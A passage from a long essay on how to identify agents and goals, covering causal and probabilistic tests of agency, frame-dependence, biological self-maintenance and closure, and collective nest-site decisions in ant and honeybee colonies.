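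The distinction between mechanisms and object-level variables is a bigger problem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that *Discovering Agents*, which MacDermott also worked on, never defines a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only in the version that has them. The objection is fair, but the repeated trials give us a practical test. A change counts as a change to a mechanism if it lasts long enough for the system to learn about it.

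Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how long we wait for it to adapt. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, if following marks led ants away from food for thousands of generations, natural selection might change the rule. We could then say that the adapting system is the ant's lineage, spread over many bodies and a very long time.

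The method also has difficulty with agents inside other agents. Kenton and colleagues consider a person and a robot with the same utility, and find that their algorithm merges the two into one agent. If each ant did adapt her own rule to bring in more food for the colony, the algorithm would likewise find a single agent, and we couldn't tell whether the colony was made up of many agents or was itself one agent. The problem is worse when agents overlap. Suppose the nurse's decision to swap a shift responds to the needs of both the ward and the choir. Terminal arrows then connect her decision to both utilities, and the algorithm merges the ward and the choir into one agent.

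We also can't put a colony and all its ants into one model. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing logically independent variables, so that no value of one rules out a value of another, but if every ant goes left, the colony's traffic can't be on the right. We therefore need one model for the ants and another for the colony. Kenton and colleagues likewise use two models for a machine learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions based on the rewards that a "critic" predicts. They regard both models as accurate, although the detailed one has two agents and the coarser one has a single agent.

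### The intentional stance

*Discovering Agents* takes its idea of an agent from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked when it makes sense to explain something's behavior by its beliefs and desires. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. On the *physical stance*, we predict from its material and the laws of physics. On the *design stance*, we predict from what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring. On the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will act as it should given its beliefs and desires. On Dennett's view, we are justified in treating something as an agent when doing so helps us predict it.

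Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent is a goal together with a tendency to choose the best way of reaching it. If we start out thinking that the two are equally likely, then after watching a system's behaviour b,

P(agent | b) = P(b | agent) / [P(b | agent) + P(b | device)]

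where each term on the right averages over many possible agents or devices.

They try this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses make its next move depend only on its last move and on what is in front of it. The agent hypotheses make it head for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. The table gives −ln P(b | device) and −ln P(b | agent), so the smaller number marks the better explanation:

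| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Based on its trip to the magenta balloon, the triangle has a probability of about 99.9% of being an agent. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counts as the action of an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident.

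In another run, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, then turns and goes to the green one. The device explanation scores 64.5. The agent explanation scores 92.1 if an agent must keep the same goal, but 30.3 if it may change its goal. So whether the movements are attributed to a device or an agent depends on which kinds of agent the observer considered beforehand. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

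The calculation also starts from a system that somebody has already picked out, with known inputs and outputs. In these experiments, the experimenter could steer the triangle. If the experimenter steered it to the magenta balloon, a goal did explain its movements, but the goal was the experimenter's. So good evidence that a goal explains some behaviour does not show where the goal is. Kenton and colleagues add that a method based only on a system's actual behaviour would get the blocked pipe wrong, because the rock's behaviour perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water.

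### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett, but their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, comes in degrees. We suppose that a system has a certain utility function, predict its choices from that, and see how much better we do than by guessing at random. The prediction has the form

π_β(d | s) ∝ e^(β E[U | d, s])

where d is a choice, s is what the system observes, and β is how reliably it chooses well. When β is 0, the choices are random. As β grows, the system almost always picks the best option. If there are n options, the score for a single choice is

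max_β E[ln π_β(d | s)] − ln(1/n)

Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and no cheese is worth −1. The best prediction uses β = ln 2, which gives exactly 80%. The first term is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, and ln(1/2) is about −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and so would one that always avoided it, because its choices would be just as predictable. A system that cannot affect the cheese scores 0.

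MacDermott and colleagues made a goal easier in a small grid experiment by enlarging the area that counted as success, and the best policy's score for that goal fell. This helps with norms that are too easy to satisfy, because success at an easy goal is weak evidence that anything was aiming for it.

The score still depends heavily on which variables we consider. Any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. A system may also get a low score because nobody thought to measure the variables its goal concerns. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and say that a system may have goals even when that evidence is lacking.

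The imaginary ant shows how interventions could help. Suppose the food is equally often on either branch, and we sometimes watch her before the traffic has settled, so the mark is on the branch with food only 80% of the time. She can see the mark but not the food, so following the mark is the best way for her both to find food and to be on the marked branch. She always follows it, so she scores 0.69, the maximum, for both goals. If we place the marks at random, her score for finding food falls to 0, because neither branch is more likely to have food, while her score for being on the marked branch stays the same. When a mark is false, though, the colony's ants follow it, find nothing and leave no new scent, so the mark fades and the traffic eventually returns to the food. Reaching food is thus a better description of the colony's goal than of the ant's. MacDermott and colleagues think that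 interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit past behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

More recent papers disagree about how much such measures can establish. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) describes a research programme that assigns beliefs to a system's internal states. These beliefs must change according to Bayes' rule as the system receives new inputs. Many interpretations of a single system usually meet this condition, and nobody is obliged to adopt any of them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that the measures only show how well a formal model fits a system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is not enough to detect agency, because a thermostat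 adjusts to its surroundings but most people would not call it an agent, and a brain keeps its capacity for agency when the body can't carry out its plans.

### Four ways that agency may depend on a frame

David Abel and colleagues make the most general argument of this kind in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues and split the last in two, so that an agent must both have a goal and adapt its behaviour to it. They then argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a further choice, and they call the set of four choices a *reference frame*.

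The first choice is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. In the physicist Niels Bohr's example, a person holds a stick, and we may count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The argument also relies on Jiang's result that some properties of a learner change with the boundary.

The second choice is a set of causal variables, which we need in order to tell whether a system is the source of its actions. They cite Kenton and colleagues and claim that in some cases one plausible set of variables contains an agent and another does not. The imaginary ants are one example.

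Their third claim is that we need a principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. We need one because every system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. We can say that a broken thermostat has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour is also consistent with valuing all outcomes equally.

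Finally, we have to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Some systems, such as the ant that follows marks, always respond to the same input in the same way. Such a system adapts if any change in output counts, since different inputs produce different outputs, but it never adapts if adapting means changing the rule that links inputs to outputs.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to a frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and say they have no formal proof. Still, it seems to establish that we must make some choices before we can test for agency. Cartesian frames already suggested this for the choice of boundary, and the example of the imaginary ants shows it for the choice of causal variables.

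### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues also say that these choices are arbitrary, which is a much stronger claim. Three of their four claims state only that more than one frame is possible. A city can be mapped in several ways, but our choice of which map to take on a walk need not be arbitrary.

All three models of the ants are possible, but we have reason to reject one and to choose between the other two according to what we want to predict or control. The model with only the ant's branch and the food predicts that she will go wherever the food is, which is wrong if somebody lays a false mark. The model that includes the mark gets this right. The colony model is useful for a different question. Somebody who wants to keep the ants off the left branch for good can move the food, without knowing anything about scent. If they wipe away the marks instead, the ants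 will soon be back.

The same standard excludes the rock that wants to be a rock. Whatever the rock does, we can say it wanted to do that, so the supposed goal never helps us predict anything. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames, and leave comparing such principles to later work. But if a principle of that kind succeeds, the choice of frame will not be arbitrary in any ordinary sense.

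Once we have fixed the question, the answer doesn't depend on the observer. Two people who both ask whether an ant colony's traffic responds to the location of food will get the same result. Preferring good predictions is still a choice, and people want to predict different things, but this applies to most scientific concepts.

A harder objection is that predictive power might eliminate agents altogether. Someone with unlimited computing power could predict every ant from physics without referring to goals. Orseau and colleagues face a version of this problem. If devices can be any computer programs, one of them can contain a planner that pursues a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount to the description, however long we watch. They suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which makes the answer depend on how heavily computation is penalised.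 The causal test is less vulnerable to the objection. Even someone who could predict every molecule would have to agree that the ant traffic would shift if the food moved, whether or not they found that fact useful.

Kenton and colleagues give practical rules that also limit the choice of variables. We should be able to say how to measure and set each variable, its values should cover all the possibilities without overlapping, and the variables should be logically independent. These rules exclude badly formed models, but we can't use them to decide whether to study the ant or the colony.

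### Variables that belong to the system

Realists about agency want more than a good choice of model. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats the regress argument about boundaries that Barandiaran and colleagues gave in 2009, and the argument is no more convincing here. The paper objects more convincingly that the intentional stance helps us predict an action but doesn't explain how the action began. As an alternative, it proposes that agents have their own laws, which hold at a coarser level of description than the laws of their parts.

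Horibe and Suzuki (2025) argue in *Agency at the Interface* that a coarse description of a system can come from the system itself, as well as from an observer who chooses convenient terms. In a cell's signalling network, the rules by which molecules interact determine which differences between molecules affect the cell's behaviour. We could say the same of the imaginary ants, who respond to which mark is stronger and not to the exact position of each scent molecule. We can check this by moving a few molecules and seeing that the ants behave the same way. "Which branch has the stronger mark" is then a variable that the ants themselves use, so we have a reason to include it in the model that doesn't depend on our interests.

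Horibe and Suzuki define agency through two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state a system anticipates and the state it reaches, which it can then correct. The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of them. The internal gap is more promising, because if a better model narrows the external gap, the system would seem to become less of an agent merely because somebody understood it better. This objection would not apply if they mean a gap that no model could close.

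One of their examples also shows that we may find a system's own variables without learning which system is the agent. When the temperature rises, the bacterium *E. coli* turns down genes it needs for using oxygen, anticipating a fall in oxygen. If experimenters reverse the usual relation between heat and oxygen, populations of the bacterium can evolve a weaker response. Each cell uses temperature as a variable, but if a single cell keeps responding to heat in the same way, Kenton and colleagues' test would locate the adaptation in the evolving lineage and not in the cell.

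## Self-maintenance within and across organisms

A bacterium that can't find food eventually dies, however an observer interprets its behaviour. On an influential view in the philosophy of biology, a goal is real and belongs to a system if the system's own upkeep depends on reaching it. Barandiaran and colleagues relied on this view when they traced the norms of living things to precariousness. If this view is right, we can find out whose goal something is by asking which system would break down if the goal weren't reached.

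### How a cell maintains itself

In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word *autopoiesis*, meaning self-production, for systems that keep producing their own parts. Their standard example is a living cell. In outline, it works like this:

1. The membrane holds enzymes and raw materials together. Without it they would drift apart, and most of the reactions would stop.
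2. The enzymes turn nutrients into new molecules, including the fatty molecules that form membranes.
3. These molecules join the membrane and replace the ones it has lost.
4. The enzymes wear out too, and other machinery in the cell builds new ones. That machinery also needs enzymes and a membrane.

Later writers made this more precise by distinguishing processes from constraints. A *constraint* shapes a process but stays the same while the process runs. For example, an enzyme can speed up a reaction in a fraction of a second and come out unchanged, but it decays over hours or days, so the cell has to keep making it. In a 2015 passage quoted in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020), Montévil and Mossio characterised biological organisation as a "closure of constraints". *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) explains their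 idea as a cycle in which one constraint guides a process that produces another constraint, which guides another process, and so on.

*Life as Plasmas* (2026) connects this cycle, called organisational closure, with Stuart Kauffman's "work-constraint cycle", in which constraints channel energy into work and the work rebuilds the constraints. An engine's cylinder also channels energy into work, by making hot gas push a piston, but that work doesn't rebuild the cylinder.

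A closed organisation still needs matter and energy from outside. In *Facing life*, McGann distinguishes a system's organisation, the pattern of dependence among its processes, from its structure, the material that carries them out. A cell's organisation is closed, but its structure has to stay open, or its processes would soon stop.

### Why a thermostat has no norms of its own

We can say a thermostat set to 20 degrees has failed if the room is at 15, but the thermostat is no worse off, because its sensor and switch last just as long in a cold room. If the owner turns the dial down to 15, the same temperature counts as a success. When a cell fails to repair its membrane, however, its reactions stop and the cell soon ceases to exist, and nobody can make that count as a success by changing a setting.

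A candle flame is a harder case because it depends on its own effects. Its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air, and both keep it burning. According to *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024), candles, tornadoes and the water cycle have a closure of processes, in which each process helps others to continue, but not necessarily a closure of constraints. The flame, for example, needs a wick but does not make one. Someone who derives norms from the closure of constraints can therefore say that the cell has norms and the flame does not.

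The distinction between constraints and processes depends on the time scale. A riverbank guides the water today, but over centuries the river reshapes the bank. *Studying self-organisation* therefore treats constraints as processes too, so that we can compare systems at many scales without deciding which of their parts are constraints. That is convenient for comparison, but it would be a poor basis for norms, because if a closure of processes were enough for norms, the water cycle would have norms of its own.

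Even in a cell, self-production gives only a crude norm. The cell either keeps producing itself or stops, so by this norm a starving bacterium in its last hour is doing as well as a well-fed one. McGann credits Di Paolo (2005) with adding *adaptivity*, which turns the sharp line between existence and death into a scale of better and worse. An adaptive bacterium responds to its decline before it becomes fatal, for example by swimming towards sugar.

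Adaptivity doesn't help explain acts that harm the organism performing them. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. If her norms come only from her own upkeep, the sting is a failure, although it looks like one of her most purposeful acts. We could say natural selection shaped the sting, but then norms no longer come only from how an organism works now. Or we could say the sting serves the upkeep of the colony, which requires closure to extend across more than one organism.

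### Closure through several bodies and the ground

A honeybee colony does seem to have a loop of this kind. Workers collect food and feed the queen and the larvae. The larvae become workers, who replace the ones that die. No worker maintains this loop alone, and it outlasts all of them.

Closure can also include parts of the environment, such as the imaginary ants' fading scent marks. A mark guides each ant who passes and hardly changes while she does, so it is a constraint on her route. The food keeps the ants alive, the ants renew the mark, and the mark leads them to food. The ants also need the sun's warmth, but nothing they do keeps the sun shining, so the sun is outside the loop. A coin beside the path is outside it too, which gives closure an advantage over the information measure A*, which rose when we added the coin.

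However, closure doesn't always determine where a system ends. Suppose a species of bee and a species of clover depend on each other, as do the same bee and a species of apple tree. These two loops share the bee. But the clover also depends on the apple, which helps feed the clover's bees, and the apple depends on the clover in the same way. All three therefore form one larger loop, as do any two loops that share a part. Counting every loop gives three self-maintaining systems here, while counting only the largest means that overlapping systems always merge, as the ward and the choir did in the test of Kenton and colleagues.

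An organisational account of ecosystems extends this reasoning to a forest. The trees shade the soil and slow its drying. Fungi in the damp soil break down fallen leaves and release nutrients for the trees. The trees constrain evaporation and the fungi constrain decay, and each helps maintain the other, so the forest may have a closure of constraints as well as of processes. It might then have a norm of its own, which could conflict with the norms of its members. When a wolf eats a deer, the deer has failed by its own norm, but the forest may do better because fewer deer are eating its saplings.

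Even if the forest has a norm, it might benefit without doing anything as a whole, like the kitten warmed by its mother. To call the forest an agent, we would also need evidence that it changes how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help to maintain it.

### Two conceptions of life in enactivism

Enactivism, an approach in cognitive science, explains minds through the activity of living bodies, and many of its supporters build on autopoiesis. McGann finds two conceptions of life in their work. In the first, a living thing is a bounded unity that its own closed organisation sets apart from the world. In the second, which owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas, an organism is part of an organism-environment system and is oriented within the world rather than separated from it. A microbe swimming up a sugar gradient, for example, responds to the sugar as a direction to move in,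 without needing to sort the world into food and non-food.

McGann thinks the tension between the two conceptions cannot be resolved, and that no single description of an agent is the correct one. But the conceptions seem easier to combine than this suggests. The microbe can be distinct from the sugar because its organisation is closed, and still need the sugar because its structure is open.

McGann's other point, that one body contains many self-maintaining networks, is more troublesome. Varela described the nervous system and the immune system as autonomous networks in 1979, and later enactivists said the same of habits. A feeding infant, for example, has to coordinate sucking, breathing and swallowing so that each supports the others. These networks can also conflict. Each cigarette may strengthen the craving that leads to the next, so a smoking habit can maintain itself while it damages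 the body. If self-maintenance is enough for a norm, the habit has its own norm, which conflicts with the smoker's.

*Beyond Individual-Centred 4E Cognition* extends this criticism, arguing that enactivists and their allies privilege individual organisms although biological systems are normally entangled with one another. It proposes *sympoiesis*, or "making together", an idea from ecological research, as an alternative to the self-maintaining individual. On this view, systems that need a constant flow of energy maintain themselves through "dynamic differentiation", without each organism having to be autonomous. Even a human being is then a "meta-organismic" agent, whose agency depends on relations beyond one organism.

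The objection to starting with the organism is reasonable, since closure isn't defined by reference to skin. But entanglement alone is weak evidence that things belong to the same agent. A person depends on gut bacteria, on crops, and on plants that release oxygen, and these can't all be parts of the person if "agent" is to refer to anything in particular. Anyone who replaces autonomy with differentiation needs to specify how much differentiation makes one agent and which relations are part of it.

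### Interaction without a larger agent

We can take interaction seriously without adding any larger agents. In 1995 Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published a model of flocking in which every particle moves at the same speed. At each step, a particle takes the average direction of the particles near it, with some random error:

θᵢ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ near i + noise

Here θᵢ is the direction of particle i, and the brackets stand for the average. When there is little noise and the particles are close enough together, they all end up moving in the same direction, without memory, planning or a leader. Above a certain noise level, the flock breaks up.

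Real objects can behave similarly. In 2018 Thutupalli and colleagues reported that self-propelled oil droplets between two walls formed bands, which soon scattered if the walls were close together but lasted if they were further apart. The droplets were the same kind each time, so to explain the difference we have to look at the flows through which they affected one another, and at how the walls changed those flows.

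Some philosophers conclude that agents take part in *interactive agential dynamics*, processes that depend on several agents and that support or limit what each can do. No participant produces such a process alone, but we need not attribute it to the group as an additional agent either. People chanting together may be an example. McGann's *Convergently Emergent* (2020) discusses Fred Cummins's work on such joint speech, which occurs in prayer, protest and sport. Each speaker keeps time with the others, so we can't explain one speaker's timing by looking only at that speaker.

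*Convergently Emergent* goes further and claims that some of the values that drive people's actions are not wholly inside any one body. The flocking model doesn't support that claim, because a flock that scatters hasn't failed to meet any norm. The model also doesn't show that interactions are something beyond the individuals, since the particles' rules, positions and random errors determine everything the flock does. It shows only that we can't predict a flock by studying one particle in isolation, which is reason enough to study interactions.

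### Whether only the animal acts

Ecological psychologists also start from the dependence between an organism and its surroundings. Their approach comes from James Gibson, who held that animals directly perceive what their surroundings offer them. A thin branch offers a perch to a bird but not to a cow, so what it offers depends on the animal as well as the branch. Some of Gibson's followers say that animal and surroundings define each other, and we shouldn't treat them as two separate things that interact. But they argue that only the animal is an agent.

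The pattern of light that reaches a walking animal's eyes depends on both the nearby surfaces and the animal's position. As the animal walks, the pattern flows, and from this flow the animal perceives both the layout of the ground and its own movement. The animal and its surroundings therefore depend on each other, but only the animal acts, because it can begin an action or refrain from one and the ground cannot.

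This argument seems decisive against the common inference that organism and environment act together because neither makes sense without the other. Swimming requires water, for example, but the swimmer does the swimming. The argument also agrees with Barandiaran and colleagues, who required an agent to be the source of the interaction.

The argument allows for some larger agents. An animal's surroundings often include other animals, which also act, so a colony might still be an agent. An agent can also have parts that do nothing by themselves. A leg bone never starts a walk, but it belongs to the animal that walks. Similarly, a scent mark could be part of a colony even though it is passive. That would depend on whether the colony maintains and uses its marks the way an animal maintains and uses its bones.

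Excluding plants is harder to justify. Gibson's followers say that a plant turning towards the light is only metabolising, which it cannot refrain from doing. But an animal can't refrain from metabolising either, so the fair comparison is between particular movements. A Venus flytrap usually stays open after one touch to a trigger hair and closes after two touches in quick succession. If this closing still doesn't count as agency because the touches trigger it, many animal reflexes don't count either. Gibson's followers do say that they are describing one kind of agency and take no position on others.

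*Convergently Emergent* reports that enactivists accuse ecological psychologists of putting all the structure in the environment before any agent arrives, while ecological psychologists accuse enactivists of making the agent construct its own world. It suggests that both schools have trouble because agency takes several forms and occurs at several scales.

### Four conditions instead of one test

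López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to separate these forms. They describe four conditions that people often run together:

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Rebuilds the constraints it depends on, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | A flame |
| Goal-directedness | Keeps or restores the conditions it needs to survive | A thermostat, whose target comes from its user |
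| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in advance, using an internal organisation that it produces and revises | A system that only corrects disturbances after they happen |
| Open-endedness | Creates new ways of sensing and acting, and new norms | A system that only adjusts its settings |

On this account, a cell could maintain itself without being an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson start from a model of a cell that makes and assembles its own parts, and delete one relation after another. Without the relations for sensing and responding, the model still maintains itself but no longer acts on its surroundings. Other deletions leave a system that has a kind of memory but no closure, or one that has a minimal closure and little else. Neither of these two systems contains the other, so the conditions can't be put in a single order from less agency to more. The conditions also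 don't require living material. A trained language model does not meet them because it does not maintain its own hardware, energy supply or standards of success, but it could be one component of a larger system that met them.

The condition for agency leaves some cases unclear, such as *E. coli*'s response to heat, which anticipates a fall in oxygen. Each cell builds the machinery for this response, but evolving populations revised it. Whether the cell anticipates in the required sense therefore depends on how much of the revising the cell must do itself.

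One of the formal requirements is also weaker than it looks. López-Díaz and Gershenson give each process a time scale τ, and say that closure requires at least one of the differences between these time scales to be positive and another to be negative. But their list of differences includes both τ_ψ − τ_θ and τ_θ − τ_ψ, where ψ and θ are two processes that help to make each other's machinery. One is positive and the other negative whenever the two processes run at different speeds, so the requirement does very little to distinguish closed systems from others.

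For groups, López-Díaz and Gershenson propose asking how closure, upkeep, anticipation and the creation of new possibilities are distributed across levels, instead of applying one yes-or-no test. A collective of cells might be only weakly autonomous as a whole but strongly agentive in some of its interactions. Groups still don't qualify as agents easily, because López-Díaz and Gershenson want evidence that a group rebuilds its own constraints, has a norm of its own, and links sensing to action in ways that its members' agency doesn't fully explain.

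They suggest a procedure for gathering part of this evidence. We name the behaviour we want to explain, the boundary and the time scale, and draw a graph of what maintains what. Then we disturb each supposed constraint and see whether the system restores it. For the imaginary ants, we could wipe away the scent mark. If the ants lay a new one, the mark passes this part of the test. If it returns only because an experimenter repaints it, the ants depend on an outside supply. We should also wipe the ground beside the trail, in case the wiping itself disturbs them. We then repeat the procedure with other boundaries and time scales.

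Their proposed *semantic closure index* shows why the other boundaries matter. It concerns "interpreters", the parts of a system that turn signals into effects, such as the ribosomes that read genetic instructions and build proteins. The index is

SCI = Σ W(i) n(i) f(i) / Σ W(i)

where W(i) is how much interpreter i matters for survival. The term n(i) is 1 if the system itself maintains the interpreter, f(i) is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and control, and each is otherwise 0. A virus has its proteins built by the ribosomes of the cell it infects. If ribosomes are the only interpreters we count, the virus alone scores 0, and the virus together with its host scores 1. For a fixed list of interpreters, enlarging the boundary can only raise the score. So the index can help us check a boundary that somebody has proposed, but it would be a bad way to choose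 one.

Very little of this has been tested. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose six measures and say that one of them, syntactic open-endedness, has already been developed and tested elsewhere. It measures whether a system keeps producing novelty beyond what a fixed, finite description could generate, but they say it is not by itself a measure of agency. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers don't agree on what open-ended evolution is.

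López-Díaz and Gershenson make predictions for the other five measures but report no results. They expect low semantic closure in the artificial vesicles that Katla and colleagues described in 2025, which grow and multiply but are not alive, and say their measures would be too permissive if the vesicles scored as strong agents. The slime mould *Physarum* is a single cell that coordinates its movements without nerves. In it, they would look for internal oscillations that predict its next movements better than present stimuli do, then disrupt the oscillations to see whether it adapts less well. They leave testing the theory experimentally to future work and describe its extension beyond single cells as "programmatic". Their question about how agency is distributed across levels can guide research on an ant colony, but they don't yet have measurements that would answer it.

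## Decisions made by insect colonies

Experiments on insect colonies give more direct evidence about groups than any of these measures, because researchers can sometimes give a colony and a lone member the same choice. If the two choose differently, the colony's choice can't simply be the lone insect's choice repeated many times.

### How ants choose a nest

Rock ants belong to the genus *Temnothorax*, whose colonies live in hollow acorns, rotten twigs and cracks in rock. These homes are fragile, so the ants often have to move. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes the procedure:

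1. A scout finds a cavity and inspects it. If it is good enough, she leads a nestmate there, which is slow. Biologists call this tandem running.
2. The nestmate inspects the cavity for herself and may start recruiting too. Ants recruit faster to better cavities, so the number of ants inside grows faster there.
3. Once the number inside reaches a certain level, the quorum, scouts stop leading nestmates and start carrying them, along with the brood. Carrying is much faster.

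Suppose the number of ants doubles every 10 minutes in a good cavity and every 15 minutes in a poor one, and the quorum is 16. If each starts with one ant, the good cavity reaches the quorum after 40 minutes, when the poor one holds about six ants. The colony then moves into the good cavity, even if no ant has seen both, as in the experiment with the automatic doors.

Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt tested whether a decoy changes how colonies and lone ants choose between two nests. Ants prefer dark nests with narrow entrances. Suppose nest A is dark but has a wide entrance, while nest B is brighter but has a narrow one. The decoy is as dark as A but has an even wider entrance. It is worse than A, so a consistent chooser would ignore it. Many animals, including people, instead become more likely to choose A, which looks good beside the decoy. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but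 not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises this and similar experiments, in which decoys influenced lone ants but not colonies. Lone ants also suffer from choice overload, which means choosing worse when there are many options, but colonies do not.

In 2013 Sasaki, Pratt and others had colonies and lone ants choose between a darker and a brighter nest, and varied how much the nests differed. Colonies chose the better nest more often than lone ants did when the difference was small, but less often when it was large. Sasaki and colleagues attributed both results to positive feedback in recruitment, which turns a slight difference in the ants' responses into a clear majority but can also commit the colony to a poorer nest that gains an early lead by chance. Lone ants also take longer to move when two nests are similar, whereas colonies take less time. The colonies' behavior seems more sensible,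 since the choice matters little when the nests are similar.

A simple model explains how a colony can choose consistently when each ant can only accept or reject a nest. Suppose 100 ants have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and each accepts any nest whose quality is at least her threshold. A nest of quality 60 gets 60 acceptances, and one of quality 55 gets 55. Adding a third nest of quality 30, which gets 30, doesn't change the other two counts. With only four ants, whose thresholds are 25, 50, 75 and 100, the two better nests would tie with two acceptances each, so a larger group can detect smaller differences. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* reports simulations in which a poor third option changed what some individual units chose but not what the group preferred. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis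 of collective rationality*, found that colonies of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* preferred the better of two options and that their workers had different thresholds.

A colony's choice depends on which nest is better, while each ant may respond only to whether a nest is good enough for her. We could test whether the colony has the goal of living in the better nest by swapping the two nests' qualities halfway through a move. If the colony finished moving into what was now the worse nest and stayed there no matter how bad it was, that would be evidence against the goal. Colonies' mistakes on easy choices suggest that they correct themselves imperfectly.

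It is also unclear how much of the colony takes part. *The influence of the few* finds that a stable "oligarchy" controls the flow of information in house-hunting ants. But a few ants can still combine their responses without any of them comparing the nests, so this finding doesn't show that these ants choose and the others follow. If we removed the influential ants, and others took over and the colony chose as well as before, it would be hard to attribute the choice to those few ants.

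### How a honeybee swarm settles on one home

When a honeybee colony splits, thousands of workers leave with the old queen and hang in a cluster while scouts search for a cavity. The swarm has only one queen, so it has to settle in one place. Its procedure resembles the ants', with one important addition:

1. A scout who finds a good cavity returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, which indicates where the cavity is. She dances for longer if it is better.
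2. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the cavity and may dance for it too. Each scout eventually stops dancing, so a site needs new recruits to keep its support.
3. Scouts from one site also give stop signals to dancers for other sites, by butting them and buzzing briefly.
4. When enough scouts are at one site together, they have reached a quorum. They return to the cluster and rouse the other bees to fly there.

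Thomas Seeley and colleagues demonstrated the third step in 2012. They offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts at each with a different colour of paint. Dancers received stop signals mainly from scouts who had visited the other box. Foraging honeybees also use stop signals, for example when a bee has been attacked at a flower patch that others are still dancing for. According to *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, a single signal seldom ends a dance, but many signals together reduce recruitment.

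We can see why it matters which dancers receive the signals by writing the process as equations. Let A and B be the fractions of scouts who support each of two equally good sites, and U the fraction who support neither. Then a version of the model in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* is

dA/dt = vU − A/v + vAU − σAB

dB/dt = vU − B/v + vBU − σAB

U = 1 − A − B

where v is the quality of the sites and σ is the strength of the stop signals. In each of the first two equations, the terms stand in turn for scouts who discover the site themselves, scouts who lose interest, scouts who follow a dance, and scouts whom the other side stops.

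Without stop signals, the scouts end up evenly divided, and they return to an even division after any small disturbance. Stop signals cost both sides the same number of scouts, σAB, but this is a smaller fraction of the larger side's supporters, so a slight lead can grow. For v greater than 1, the even division breaks down when

σ > 4v³ / (v² − 1)²

If σ is 2 and both sites are mediocre (v = 2), the right-hand side is about 3.6 and the swarm stays divided, with about 41% of scouts supporting each site. If both sites are excellent (v = 5), the right-hand side is about 0.9, and about 84% of scouts end up supporting one site and 12% the other. The swarm therefore tends to wait when both options are poor, in case something better turns up, but picks one without delay when both are good.

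If scouts stopped dancers for both sites indiscriminately, the even division would remain stable however strong the signals were. Painting the bees let Seeley and colleagues see which dancers the scouts stopped, which they could not have learned from the swarm's final choice. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* similarly compares four kinds of inhibition in foraging and finds that the kind strongly affects how well a colony adapts when the better feeder changes.

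A scout can tell roughly how many bees are with her at a site, so individual bees detect a quorum. But no bee has to know how support is divided between the sites, even though this division determines which site gains support. If swarms usually flew to the first acceptable site their scouts found, even when a much better one appeared later, we would have reason to say that they have the goal of agreeing on a home but not of finding a good one.

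### When a colony leaves a hot nest

A colony-level response is not always evidence of a goal. Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, warmed the ground under nests of the clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, until the whole colony left. Larger colonies left at higher temperatures. The response therefore depends on colony size as well as heat, although no ant needs to count her nestmates. Gal and Kronauer reproduced this response in a model in which ants excite others nearby while the colony as a whole inhibits them.

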